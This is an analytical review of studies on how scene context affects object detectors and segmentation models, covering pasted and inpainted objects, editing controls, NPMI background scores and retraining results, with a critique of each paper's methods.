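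Wang and Su pasted objects into 500 COCO photographs and tested eight detectors on the results: commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four public models. Of the 292,206 edited images, 38,345 (13.1%) caused an error. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 15.6% across detectors. They checked about 800 of the images by hand and found only detections that disappeared or appeared without reason, with no wrong labels or badly placed boxes. In one street scene, adding a vehicle made a detector miss a person on a bicycle and several cars that it had found before.

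The 13.1% somewhat overstates how often an inserted object causes an error. It includes 9,386 images in which MetaOD moved an object after already finding an error, and these were counted only if the error persisted. Without them, 28,959 of 282,820 images caused an error, or 10.2%. Wang and Su also chose the positions because they cause errors. In a trial on 50 photographs, placing a bird near an existing object caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 when the bird went to a random free position. The images are not independent, because hundreds of them can share one background. Because the detector's original output serves as the truth, a false positive that disappears after the edit counts as an error even though the output has improved.

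MetaOD places objects realistically, so it tests something different from a transplant into the wrong scene. It adds a car to a street that already has cars, at about their size and next to one of them, so the new car mostly suits its surroundings. Wang and Su left the new car out of the check because unnatural blending could affect whether it is detected, and those errors would be a poor guide to ordinary use. A high error rate therefore means that detections of existing objects are unstable when another is added nearby. That matters on a road, where another vehicle arrives every few seconds, but the test doesn't show whether a detector can find a pedestrian on a motorway.

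The realism is also fairly superficial. MetaOD has no model of the ground, so it can paste in a car that is the right size but doesn't rest on the ground. To support their claim that the edited pictures look natural, Wang and Su compare the distribution of edge directions in each picture before and after editing, and find 98% to 99% agreement. But nearly all of the picture is unchanged, so the agreement would be high almost anywhere the object was pasted.

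### Could the cutting and pasting cause the errors?

The obvious objection to transplant experiments is that the detector may be responding to bad editing. A pasted object can have sharp edges, the wrong light and the wrong scale. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) notes that pasted objects can also have inconsistent shadows, mismatched colours and the wrong perspective. An object with all these defects is unlike anything in the detector's training images, even when the scene suits it. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their method creates abrupt edges, which may be rare in natural images.

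There is good evidence that networks pick up these edges. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) trained Faster R-CNN to find 11 grocery products using only images of the products pasted onto photographs of rooms, then tested it on real photographs of kitchens. Mean AP was 0.659 with plain cut edges, 0.689 with edges softened by a Gaussian blur, and 0.737 when they used several kinds of blending and repeated each scene with only the blending changed. Their explanation is that if every product in the training images has a cut edge, the network can learn to find products by their cut edges, which are missing in a real kitchen, and that varying the edges prevents this.

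The edges left by pasting don't always harm a detector. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding*, tried to separate the effect of editing from that of context. They trained a separate detector for each of five classes: aeroplane, bicycle, bird, boat and bottle. Detectors trained only on objects pasted into random scenes had an average AP of 0.339 on real photographs. They also trained detectors on objects that they had enlarged by 20% to 50%, recoloured slightly and pasted back over the originals. These reached 0.516, compared with 0.487 for training on unedited objects. The edges and colour changes therefore did not visibly lower AP when objects stayed in their original surroundings, and most of the loss in the random scenes probably came from the change of surroundings.

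The improvement from re-pasting may be smaller than it looks. The paper's five class scores for the unedited version average 0.507, not the stated 0.487. Enlarging the objects also adds variety to the training images, which could hide some damage from the edges. But neither problem is large enough to explain the drop to 0.339.

Both studies edited the training images and tested on real ones. In a transplant experiment, the detector trains on real photographs and first encounters a cut edge during the test, so it has had no chance to learn to ignore the edge and no reason to learn to look for it. Neither study therefore shows how much of the detector's trouble with the elephant came from its cut outline. They do show that editing can change results by several points and that surroundings can change them by more, so it is worth measuring both in the same experiment.

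### Controls

The best control is to put the object back where it came from. Simply copying a pedestrian's pixels and pasting them at exactly the same position tests nothing, because it reproduces the original photograph. The experimenter has to remove the pedestrian, fill the hole with generated background, and then paste her back with the same blending and file compression as in the real transplant. Her outline then has the same defects as in the transplant, including any cutout errors such as a missing strand of hair or bag strap. Because her surroundings are still right, any drop in recall is due to the editing.

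Pasting an object back into its original place can't reveal the effects of wrong light or wrong scale, because both remain right. To test for those effects, the experimenter also needs to paste the object into another ordinary place. For example, a pedestrian could be moved to a different crosswalk, where the sun may be on the wrong side and the camera may have a different sharpness, as may also be true in the unusual scene.

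The correct size for a pasted person depends on where she stands in the picture. On a flat road, with a level camera 1.5 metres above it, the height in pixels of a person 1.7 metres tall is 1.7/1.5, or 1.13, times the distance in pixels from the horizon down to her feet. If her feet are 70 pixels below the horizon, she should be about 79 pixels tall, and at 140 pixels below it she should be about 159. If an experimenter pastes the 79-pixel figure at the lower position, it will represent a person 85 centimetres tall. Enlarging the figure corrects its size but makes it blurrier than its surroundings. It is better to choose a new position at the same height in a picture taken with the same camera, so that the figure needs no resizing.

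Some blending methods alter the pasted object. Gradient-domain cloning, also called Poisson blending, keeps the differences between the object's neighbouring pixels but shifts its colours until its border matches the new background, so a dark coat pasted onto pale concrete becomes paler. Learned harmonisation adjusts the object's colours with a trained network. Both make the picture more convincing, but the experiment is meant to keep the object's pixels identical in the two scenes, and these methods change them. More blending does not reliably improve detection either. In the grocery experiment, mean AP was 0.584 with Poisson blending alone and 0.659 with plain cut edges. *Augmentation for small object detection* (2019) found no benefit from blurring the edges of small pasted objects. AP for small objects was 0.170 to 0.173 with the blur and 0.179 without it.

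No single pasting method can be trusted on its own. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated their background swaps with different methods and found the same trends each time. The backgrounds being compared should look similar immediately around the object, because a cut edge that is hard to see in a crowd may stand out against a clear sky. The effects of editing and context would then interact, and subtracting one drop in performance from another would not separate them. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so objects transplanted in lidar data have no colours to match. They still need the right scale, and the points they would block must be hidden.

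For errors in the other objects, as in the living room, a matching control would be an elephant-shaped patch of carpet or wall pasted at the same positions. If the detector also misses the cup when the carpet patch is there, the elephant's identity did not cause the error.

### Generating the object instead of cutting it out

Newer image generators can draw an object directly into a scene, which removes the cut edge and usually gets the light about right. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used one to build COinCO, a set of 97,722 edited COCO images. In each image they masked a rectangle slightly larger than one randomly chosen object, then had the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion fill it with an object from a random COCO class. Models that can answer questions about pictures then labelled each new object as in or out of context,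 based on its location, its size and whether it usually occurs with the other objects in the scene. One of these models agreed with human annotators on 77.6% of 477 objects checked.

COinCO is useful for its purpose, training programs to recognise that something is out of place, but it is a poor test of whether detectors miss such objects. Yang and colleagues used a detector to check that the generator had drawn the requested object. They kept an image if YOLOv8x found the new object inside the rectangle. If it didn't, they tried up to two more times, with a question-answering model as a second judge, and discarded the image if those attempts also failed. Objects that the detector couldn't find in a strange place were the most likely to be discarded, so running YOLOv8x on the finished set would undercount its misses.

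In their own check of 1,000 images, YOLOv8x found 67.9% of the objects that people accepted as successfully drawn, while Grounding DINO, which searches for objects named in text, found 38.7%. These figures mix objects in suitable and unsuitable places, and there is no matching set of real objects, so they do not measure the detectors' recall on out-of-context objects. A detector may miss a generated horse because it is in a kitchen or because its head is badly drawn.

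The generator's success rate has the same ambiguity. The generator succeeded most often with animals and food, and less often with furniture and electronics. Yang and colleagues link furniture's low rate to its dependence on context. But an attempt counted as a success only if a detector or a second model confirmed the object, so a sofa on a beach could fail because Stable Diffusion drew it poorly or because YOLOv8x did not recognise it there.

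A more serious problem for controlled experiments is that a generator changes the object and the context together, because it draws a new pedestrian for each scene and adapts the figure to fit. A cut-out pedestrian stays the same across scenes. An experimenter could generate one pedestrian and paste it into every scene, but pasting would reintroduce the cut edges.

Generated regions also contain artefacts, most of them invisible to people. Four programs for finding manipulated regions worked to some extent on COinCO without further training, and the best, CAT-Net, reached a pixel-level F1 score of 0.765, where 1 would be perfect. The traces may extend beyond the edited region, because many generators compress the whole image into a smaller code and then decode it, which slightly changes every pixel. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) restored the original pixels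 everywhere outside the edited region and retested programs for recognising generated images. One program's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 55.4%. Accuracy was between 53% and 62% for all seven ways of blending the edges, so the programs had mostly been using traces outside the edit rather than at its border.

A transplant experiment that compares an untouched photograph with a generated edit therefore also compares two different backgrounds. The experimenter should either put the control image through the same compression or restore the original pixels outside the edited region. COinCO merges the new region into the original photograph, which should limit the problem. Programs for recognising generated images are trained to find such traces, but these results do not show that an ordinary object detector responds to them.

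Running the edited picture through a generator to smooth the join may do more harm than good. In *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024), people compared pictures with and without this extra pass. It made no significant difference in 71% of cases, made the picture clearly less realistic in 25%, and improved it in people's view in only 4%. The damage was most noticeable in text and traffic signs, and one bicycle sign became impossible to interpret. In a road scene, such damage changes the context in a way the experimenter did not intend.

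### A worked example with 500 pedestrians

To combine these controls, an experimenter could take, say, 500 pedestrians from street photographs and run one detector on four versions of each. The implausible place could be the surface of a harbour, with the pedestrian pasted at a height in the picture that fits their size.

| Version | Pedestrians found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 450 | 90% |
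| Removed and re-pasted in place | 430 | 86% |
| Pasted in another ordinary place | 420 | 84% |
| Pasted in an implausible place | 350 | 70% |

The drop from the first row to the last is 20 points, which is what an experimenter without controls would report. Of those, 4 come from cutting the pedestrian out and pasting her back, and another 2 from moving her to a different ordinary street. The remaining 14 points are the estimated effect of the implausible place.

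Because the same 500 people appear in every row, the experimenter can follow each one from the ordinary place to the implausible one:

| | Found in implausible place | Missed in implausible place |
|---|---|---|
| Found in ordinary place | 330 | 90 |
| Missed in ordinary place | 20 | 60 |

The detector lost 90 pedestrians and gained 20, perhaps because open water is a plainer background than a street. The net loss is 70 out of 500, or 14 points. Only the 110 people whose result changed contribute to the uncertainty in any important way. With b = 90 lost, c = 20 gained and n = 500, the standard error of the difference is

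√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(110 − 9.8) / 500 = 0.020

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recall, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 10 to 18 points. If the experimenter had used separate groups of 500 people for the ordinary and implausible places, the same recalls would have given an interval of about 9 to 19 points. Pairing makes the estimate more precise. It also shows that the detector lost 21% of the people it had found before, a loss that the difference in recall understates.

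The calculation treats the 500 results as independent. If the experimenter pasted all the pedestrians into the same 20 harbour photographs, one dark photograph could account for many of the misses, and the uncertainty would be larger than calculated. Researchers usually correct for this by repeating the calculation many times, randomly drawing whole photographs rather than single pedestrians.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for defects left by the editing. Lighting that looks acceptable on a second street may look wrong over water, in which case the editing would still cause part of the 14-point gap. The simplest check is to repeat the last two rows with a different blending method. If the gap were 14 points with plain edges and 6 with blended ones, the editing method would affect the result more than sampling error does, and the experimenter could not attribute all 14 points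 to the harbour.

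## Do detections fall as the background becomes less typical?

Detections fall when an object stands in front of a background where it rarely occurs, but the decline isn't steady. In ContextShift, the benchmark by Zlotnikov and colleagues, five detectors did best against backgrounds midway between unusual and typical. They found far fewer objects at the unusual end and somewhat fewer at the typical end. The objects come from COCO's everyday photographs, only some are road users, and none of the tests uses driving video.

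### What each edit cost

The detectors are Faster R-CNN, YOLO26m and three that use transformers: Deformable DETR, RF-DETR-L and D-FINE-L. Zlotnikov and colleagues ran them with their published weights on 4,952 COCO photographs and on edited copies. In some copies they moved, shrank, enlarged or rotated one object. In others they replaced everything behind the objects with a flat colour, a smooth gradient or a cloudy noise pattern. In a separate test they used real scenes from Places365 as the backgrounds.

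They summarise each edit with a relative AP, which is the average AP over the mild and severe versions of the edit divided by the AP on the original photographs. A value of 1 means no loss. The table shows averages over the five detectors, calculated from the paper's results for each one, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Edit | Relative AP | Change in misses |
|---|---|---|
| Object enlarged | 1.05 | −8% (−12% to −5%) |
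| Object moved within its photograph | 0.94 | +16% (0% to +41%) |
| Object shrunk | 0.81 | +106% (+41% to +168%) |
| Object rotated | 0.57 | +93% (+62% to +147%) |
| Flat colour behind | 0.95 | +13% (−3% to +43%) |
| Gradient behind | 0.91 | +20% (+6% to +51%) |
| Noise pattern behind | 0.82 | +32% (+11% to +67%) |
| Real scene behind | 0.80 | +46% (+24% to +72%) |

Rotation and shrinking caused the most misses, but they change the object's own pixels, so they are poor evidence about context. A flat-colour background raised misses much less than a real scene did. It removes every helpful contextual cue but adds no misleading ones. Faster R-CNN had the largest rise in misses for every edit except enlargement, so the newer detectors are somewhat less sensitive, though all are still affected.

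### Scoring how typical a background is

Zlotnikov and colleagues rank backgrounds by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often an object and a type of scene occur together with how often they would by chance:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / (−log₂ P(o, p))

P(o) is the share of images that contain object o, P(p) is the share that show scene type p, and P(o, p) is the share with both. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when o and p occur together as often as they would by chance.

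Suppose 30% of images contain a person, 2% show a motorway, and 0.2% show a person on a motorway. If the two were independent, 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.6% of images would show both, so people appear on motorways a third as often as expected. Dividing log₂(1/3), which is −1.58, by −log₂ 0.002, which is 8.97, gives an NPMI of about −0.18. Zlotnikov and colleagues report the same score for pizza in a Zen garden, 0.87 for pizza in a pizzeria, and about 0 for pizza in an indoor pub.

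The score depends on how common the object is as well as how well it suits the scene. If every motorway image in the example contained a person, the NPMI would still be only 0.31, because people are common everywhere. With 365 scene types of equal size, a class that appears in 30% of images could score at most about 0.20. Rare classes are limited at the low end instead. A class in 0.1% of the 1.8 million Places365 images would share about five images with a given scene type by chance, and if it shares only one, its score is −0.11. High scores therefore come mostly from rarer classes and very low scores mostly from common ones, so comparing the two ends of the scale partly means comparing different kinds of object.

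The probabilities come from a detector, YOLO-World, which finds objects named in text. Zlotnikov and colleagues ran it over the Places365 images and recorded which of COCO's 80 classes it found in each scene type. If YOLO-World tends to miss people in deserts, people in deserts will look rarer than they are. The researchers recalculated the scores with each of the five tested detectors, and the results agreed fairly well with the originals (correlations of 0.68 to 0.78). However, detectors with similar training could make the same errors. The scores also describe Places365, while the tested detectors were trained on COCO, which has a different mix of scenes.

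### Swapping the background

For the main test, Zlotnikov and colleagues started with 1,079 photographs, each containing a single object, and pasted each object onto 30 backgrounds spread along the scale. The 30 object classes include person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus and truck, but also train, traffic light, zebra, sink and book. The published averages pool the classes, so they give no separate figure for people or cyclists.

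Misses rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false positives fell by 33% to 61%. These changes are relative, so a detector that missed 10 of 100 objects in the original photographs would miss 19 after a 90% rise and about 33 after a 227% rise. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this pattern prediction suppression, meaning that the detector returns fewer boxes overall rather than replacing correct boxes with wrong ones.

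The fall in false positives is weaker evidence for suppression than it looks. The researchers used only backgrounds in which a detector had found nothing, but they did not screen the original photographs this way. The new scenes therefore contain little that a detector could mistake for an object, so false positives and the total number of boxes would probably fall even if context had no influence on the pasted object. Screening the backgrounds would not explain the rise in misses.

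The size of that rise depends heavily on the choice of backgrounds. The formula in the paper's appendix averages over the whole scale and weights each stretch by its width, regardless of how many object-background pairs it contains. The most compatible fifth of the pairs spans 0.04 to 0.74, about 60% of the scale's width. If Zlotnikov and colleagues applied the formula as written, the figure of 90% to 227% mostly describes backgrounds that suit the object, whereas a reader would naturally assume the opposite.

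Two alternative rankings also show that no single number can describe the effect of an unusual background. When the researchers ranked backgrounds by raw co-occurrence frequency, the change in misses ranged from −15% to +23%, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than in the original photographs. When they ranked them by the overlap in spelling between the object's name and the scene's name, which has no bearing on what a scene looks like, misses rose by 40% to 126%. The detectors returned fewer boxes in every case, whichever ranking was used.

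Poor pasting could also cause misses. To check this, Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the 32,370 swaps with five settings, from a raw cut-out to heavy softening of the edges, brightness matching and blur. The size of the losses varied with the setting, but the curves kept the same general shape. Cut edges are therefore unlikely to explain all the misses. However, none of the settings makes the object rest on the ground or gives it the right size for its new scene, so the check can't rule out errors from those causes. The default setting also changes the object's brightness by up to 15% and blurs it slightly, so its pixels are only approximately the same in every scene.

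### Missing boxes and low scores

To find out how many of the missed objects a lower threshold could recover, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted the objects that had at least one candidate, here a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, before and after the swap. They also compared the confidence of the best candidate. Each fifth of the scale contains the same number of object-background pairs:

| Compatibility | NPMI | Change in objects with a candidate | Change in confidence |
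|---|---|---|---|
| Least compatible fifth | −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth | −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle fifth | −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth | −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Most compatible fifth | 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Suppose 95 of 100 objects have a candidate in their original photographs, with an average confidence of 0.80. Against the least compatible backgrounds, about 74 would still have one, with an average confidence of about 0.77. Nearly all of those 74 would pass a threshold of 0.25. The other 21 of the original 95 would have no candidate, so no threshold could recover them. When Zlotnikov and colleagues lowered the threshold step by step to 0.01, they recovered some of the lost objects, but a substantial gap remained.

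The contrast between 22.5% and 3.3% is probably a little too sharp. The confidence figure includes only objects that have a candidate both before and after the swap, so it leaves out the most affected objects, whose scores fall so far that their candidates disappear. The line between "low score" and "no candidate" is also partly a matter of definition, because the paper's protocol ignores boxes that score below 0.01. In practice, the distinction matters little for a vehicle. A detector running at a threshold of 0.01 would return too many false boxes to be useful, so a person whose box scores 0.009 is effectively missed.

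The invented pedestrian on the motorway has an NPMI of −0.18, just inside the second fifth, where the loss of candidates is 7.3%. If people appeared on motorways half as often, in 0.1% of images, the NPMI would be −0.26 and the pair would fall in the least compatible fifth, where the loss is three times as large. Whether a real motorway counts as mildly or severely unusual would therefore depend on the image collection.

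### Why the middle does best

Performance peaks where object and scene occur together slightly less often than chance predicts. Zlotnikov and colleagues explain the declines on either side of this peak differently. An unusual scene provides few cues that the object is there, so the detector forms fewer candidate detections. In a very typical scene, they suggest, the detector has learned a narrow range of light, size and arrangement, and it performs worse when a pasted object only partly matches that range. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Near the peak, the scene gives little indication of whether the object is present, and the detector relies on the object itself.

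The explanation of the unusual end is reasonable. The explanation of the typical end can be tested. It attributes the decline to a mismatch between the pasted object and a familiar scene, so the decline should disappear in unedited photographs, where the light, size and arrangement are right. Zlotnikov and colleagues ran the detectors on unedited photographs, and the decline remained. AP was 6% to 14% lower in the most compatible fifth than in the middle one, and misses were 8% to 23% higher. They take this as evidence that pasting doesn't explain the whole pattern, which is fair, but it also means that their explanation of the typical end is incomplete.

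The mix of classes is a likelier cause of at least part of the decline at the top of the scale. Only fairly rare classes can score well above zero, and they tend to do so in specialised places. Books in a library, for example, are extremely typical but hard to detect, because they are numerous, narrow and mostly hidden behind one another. In the raw-frequency ranking, AP rose steeply at the bottom of the scale and then levelled off without declining, which fits this explanation.

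The screening of backgrounds may also contribute to the peak for pasted objects. A pizzeria in which a detector finds no table, chair or cup is unusual, so the "typical" scenes that passed the screening may not have been very typical. Plotting a separate curve for each class, with the same objects at every level of typicality, would show how much of the peak remains. For now, the drop in detections on unusual backgrounds is better supported than the drop on typical ones, and these results don't justify concluding that a pedestrian on an ordinary street is hard to detect because the setting is too familiar.

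### The same pattern in unedited photographs

The unedited photographs are also the best test of unusual backgrounds, because they have no pasting artefacts. Zlotnikov and colleagues divided about 36,000 labelled objects in the COCO photographs into fifths by the NPMI of the object and its scene. In the least compatible fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower than in the middle fifth, and misses were 29% to 66% higher.

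However, this compares different objects, and objects in unlikely scenes differ in other ways. Someone taking a photograph in a kitchen usually points the camera at the kitchen, so a car in the picture may be small, seen through the window and half hidden by a curtain. Detectors would often miss that car on a street too. Differences in size, occlusion, blur or the mix of classes could produce much of the 23% to 35% without any effect of context. The scene labels also add some noise, because a program assigned them and may have mislabelled the very photographs whose contents are unusual.

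The pasted and unedited tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement on the most unusual backgrounds is more convincing than either result alone. The researchers could make the unedited comparison fairer by restricting it to objects of the same class, similar size and similar visibility. They recommend splitting the candidate analysis of pasted objects by size, and the same step would be more useful in the unedited comparison.

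### From the sidewalk to the lane

NPMI scores the whole scene, so it gives a pedestrian on a sidewalk the same score as one in the traffic lane of the same street. The closest test of this difference comes from Zlotnikov and colleagues, who moved an object within its own photograph. The relative AP was 0.94, and only 0.9% of objects lost their candidates.

In the main paper's summary row for this test, the mean for misses lies outside the stated range, so the row contains an error. The results for the individual detectors are more useful. Misses changed by −0.2% for YOLO26m, +8.9% for Deformable DETR, +12.0% for RF-DETR-L, +20.7% for D-FINE-L and +40.7% for Faster R-CNN, a mean of +16.4%. With the mean increase, a detector that missed 10 of 100 people on the sidewalk would miss about 12 in the lane, or about 14 if it behaved like Faster R-CNN.

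The distances objects move in these tests are comparable to a real step off the kerb. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 20 metres away who moves 4 metres sideways shifts by 200 pixels, or about 16% of the width of a 1,280-pixel image. Zlotnikov and colleagues required enough free space to move the object by 40% of the image. If moving a person from one part of a street to another made ordinary detectors fail severely, a test like this would probably have shown some sign of it.

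This result is still indirect. The free-space requirement left 1,355 photographs, and a pedestrian in a crowd or between parked cars would rarely qualify. The average also mixes sideways moves, which can leave a person standing on the ground, with upward moves, which leave the person floating at the wrong size. It gives a dog moved across a lawn the same weight as a person moved into traffic. When the person is on a motorway, everything around them changes, so the background swaps are more relevant evidence for that case.

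The moved objects were also cut and pasted, but they stayed in a scene with the right light and sharpness. Because the loss from moving them was small, cutting and pasting alone probably explains only a small part of the losses after a background swap. A mismatch in light or scale between the object and its new scene could explain more.

### Retraining as a test of the cause

If detectors miss objects because their training images almost always showed those objects in the usual places, detectors trained on objects in unusual places should miss fewer. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested this with YOLO26m. They retrained it on COCO's 118,000 training photographs plus about 11,000 edited ones, using a different type of edit in each run, and compared it with a version retrained on COCO alone. The pasted objects had different background scenes in training than in the test.

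| Edit in the test | Relative AP, COCO only | Relative AP, same type of edit in training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object shrunk | 0.815 | 0.935 | 65% |
| Object rotated | 0.594 | 0.823 | 56% |
| Background swapped | 0.346 | 0.385 | 6% |

Training on rotated or shrunk objects removed more than half of the corresponding loss, while training on swapped backgrounds removed very little. Even the 6% may be an overestimate, since a detector trained on pasted objects can learn to recognise traces of pasting, which are also present in the test. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that prediction suppression is "largely data-driven". The rotation and shrinking results fit that conclusion, but the evidence for backgrounds falls well short of it. The 11,000 images may have been too few to change how the network uses a scene. Alternatively, much of the loss may come from interference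 between unfamiliar pixels, or from wrong light and scale, in which case it would persist however many unusual places the training images contained. Repeating the run with ten times as many swapped backgrounds would be a good way to test these explanations.

The paper's other evidence that retraining helps is also weaker than stated. It reports that retraining on background swaps raised the average by 11.3 points on types of edit the model had not trained on. But the retrained model's average of 0.879 leaves out the background test, which is by far the hardest, while the baseline's 0.767 includes it. Over the same four edits, the baseline averages 0.872, so the gain is less than one point.

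Adding any of the eight kinds of images to the training set reduced misses on unedited photographs, by 9% to 22%. The reported AP also rose, from 0.877 to as much as 0.904, but in every row it equals 1 minus the number of misses per image, so it appears to be recall and adds no information about false positives. The retrained models returned 22% to 36% more boxes, and the results don't show how many of the extra boxes were correct. Noise backgrounds reduced misses the most and shrinking was a close second, which suggests that the models benefited from more varied training images in general more than from learning something specific about context.

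Earlier work on pasting objects into training images gave mixed results. In *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018) trained on 1,464 photographs and found that pasting objects at random places lowered average AP by about one point, while pasting them at places a network classified as suitable raised it by four. In *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) pasted objects at random into COCO's much larger training set and gained 1.3 points on average across seven models.

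In a later paper, Dvornik and colleagues suggest that random placement probably forces a detector to ignore context and focus on the object's appearance, which would be useful for detecting a person on a motorway. But both groups tested on ordinary photographs, where the surroundings nearly always help. A detector that had learned to ignore the surroundings could score a point lower on those photographs and still find more people in unusual places.

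## What happens when the road, sidewalk or nearby objects are removed?

Removing a familiar nearby object or surface changes a model's output in a minority of cases. When researchers erased cars from street photographs, a model that labels every pixel changed its labelling of the sidewalk in 22% of the photographs. When another group blanked out the road inside a vehicle detector, the share of cars it found fell from 76% to 65%. The first experiment is better controlled but did not test a detector. In the second, part of the loss may have occurred because a blanked-out road is unlike anything in the training images.

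### Erasing one object and checking the rest

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, erased one object at a time and measured how a model's output changed for the rest of the image. They took each object's outline from the dataset's labels, widened it slightly, deleted everything inside it and filled the hole with an inpainting network. They erased only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture, because the network would otherwise have to generate most of the scene. For the same reason, they never erased roads or sky. Their street results therefore show how cars affect the labelling of the road, but don't show how the road affects the detection of cars.

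The first model tested was a classifier trained on COCO. It gives each class one score for the whole picture and draws no boxes. Erasing a keyboard from a photograph should lower the keyboard score more than erasing a nearby monitor does. In one photograph, however, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard erased and 1.99 with the monitors erased.

To count such violations, let S_c be the classifier's score for class c, I − c the photograph with c erased, and I − d the photograph with some other object d erased:

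V_min(c) = (images where the lowest S_c(I − d) is below S_c(I − c)) / (images that contain c)

V_mean(c) = (images where the average S_c(I − d) is below S_c(I − c)) / (images that contain c)

Suppose a photograph contains a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse. The keyboard score is 2.0 with the keyboard removed, 1.5 with the monitor removed and 4.0 with the mouse removed. The photograph violates the strict rule because 1.5 is lower than 2.0. It passes the other rule because the average of 1.5 and 4.0 is 2.75, which is higher than 2.0.

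Averaged over all classes, the strict rate was 34% and the mean rate was 24%. The strict rate depends partly on how many objects are in each photograph, because each additional object is another chance for a single removal to push the score too low. If a keyboard were badly erased, with an edge or a shadow still visible, both rates would also count that as a fault of the classifier.

A high AP did not guarantee few violations of the strict rule. The classifier had an AP of 0.88 for computer mice but broke the rule in more than 90% of cases, while for zebras, elephants and giraffes it had high AP and few violations. Shetty and colleagues suggest that a classifier overuses context when a small, difficult object nearly always appears with an easy one. That fits the probabilistic account of context, because they shrank the photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, and at that size a mouse can be a dozen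 pixels wide. Likewise, in a photograph of a small, distant figure and a kite, the classifier gave "person" a higher score with the figure erased than with the kite erased.

### Removing the cars from a street

The second model, UPerNet, performs semantic segmentation, which means that it assigns a class to every pixel. Shetty and colleagues trained it on ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor photographs. Here IoU compares two regions of pixels instead of two boxes: the pixels that the model labels as sidewalk and the pixels that really are sidewalk. The affected-image ratio is the share of photographs in which erasing d changes the IoU of c by at least a threshold α:

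AR(c, d) = (images where |IoU_c(I − d) − IoU_c(I)| ≥ α) / (images that contain both c and d)

Erasing cars affected the road in 21% of images and the sidewalk in 22%. Shetty and colleagues do not give a value for α, so these figures show how often the labelling changed but not by how much. They also include improvements. Most of the average changes were for the worse, but erasing an armchair helped the model label the remaining chairs and sofas.

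The supplement to the 2019 version of *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* adds results for four more segmentation networks. Erasing cars affected their sidewalk segmentation in 18% to 22% of images. The least accurate network was affected least often and the most accurate was affected most often, so there is no sign that better networks depend less on cars.

Shetty and colleagues also compared unedited photographs with and without cars. The table shows the IoU for the original model and for one that they retrained on edited images:

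| | 258 images with cars | 149 images without cars |
|---|---|---|
| Road, original model | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Road, retrained model | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Sidewalk, original model | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Sidewalk, retrained model | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The original model's sidewalk IoU is 27 points lower in photographs without cars, but this gap cannot all be attributed to the missing cars. Streets with no cars in view are often of a different kind, such as alleys without a kerb, village lanes or paved squares, where even a person may be unsure what counts as sidewalk. The same error also lowers IoU more when the sidewalk is narrower. Missing a 10-pixel edge gives an IoU of 0.9 on a sidewalk 100 pixels wide, but 0.5 on one 20 pixels wide.

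The removal edit avoids this problem because the two images show the same street, with and without its cars, and the light, kerb and sidewalk width don't change. However, the edit adds a patch of generated pixels where the cars were.

Shetty and colleagues argue that these patches did not cause the changes. One of their reasons is that most removals had no effect, and the effects were concentrated in particular pairs such as cars and sidewalks, whereas artefacts should disturb everything. I think this is weak evidence, because cars stand on roads, and erasing them leaves generated pixels exactly where the model has to distinguish road from sidewalk. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), which describes a method that inpaints patches of road to find obstacles on them, reports inpainting imperfections at road markings, in fine texture and near the edges of a patch.

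Their other reason is a control that deserves wider use. They mirrored the car's outline onto the other side of the picture, then erased and refilled that region instead of the car. This barely changed the model's output, while erasing the car changed it a lot. But they show this only for example pictures with a car and a sign, and a mirrored outline may land on a wall or a hedge. A stricter control would be to erase and refill a car-sized patch of empty road next to the car in every image, which would also give a rate to subtract from the 22%.

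### What retraining changed

If models rely on cars because nearly all the training images contained them, then training on streets without cars should help. Shetty and colleagues added photographs with objects erased to the training set and removed those objects from the labels. For segmentation, the share of images in which the most influential removal affected the road fell from 21% to 9%, and the share for the sidewalk fell from 22% to 14%. Overall accuracy did not fall, with a mean IoU of 0.385 compared with 0.377 without the edited photographs.

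The improvement partly carried over to real photographs. As the table shows, the retrained model gained 6 points on sidewalks without cars and lost 2 points on sidewalks with them, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of photograph from 27 points to 19. The remaining gap probably reflects both the difficulty of the car-free streets and leftover dependence on cars, but the data can't separate the two.

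Which objects were erased mattered more than how well the holes were filled. Picking objects at random cut the mean IoU to 0.320, because ADE20K contains beds, sofas and mountains that leave very large holes. Favouring small objects gave 0.379. Leaving the holes unfilled still gave 0.375, so inpainting matters much less for training than for testing.

The classifier was trained in two ways. The first method erased a random object, which lowered the strict violation rate from 34% to 32% and raised the mean AP on UnRel, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual relations, from 0.50 to 0.54. The second penalised the classifier for every violation, which cut the strict rate to 25% and the mean rate to 14%, though it reached only 0.52 on UnRel. Training a model to pass a test on edited photographs improves its results on that test, but may help less in real unusual scenes. When every training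 photograph contained at least two objects, the order on UnRel reversed, with 0.51 for the second method and 0.49 for the first, so I would not read much into a difference of two points.

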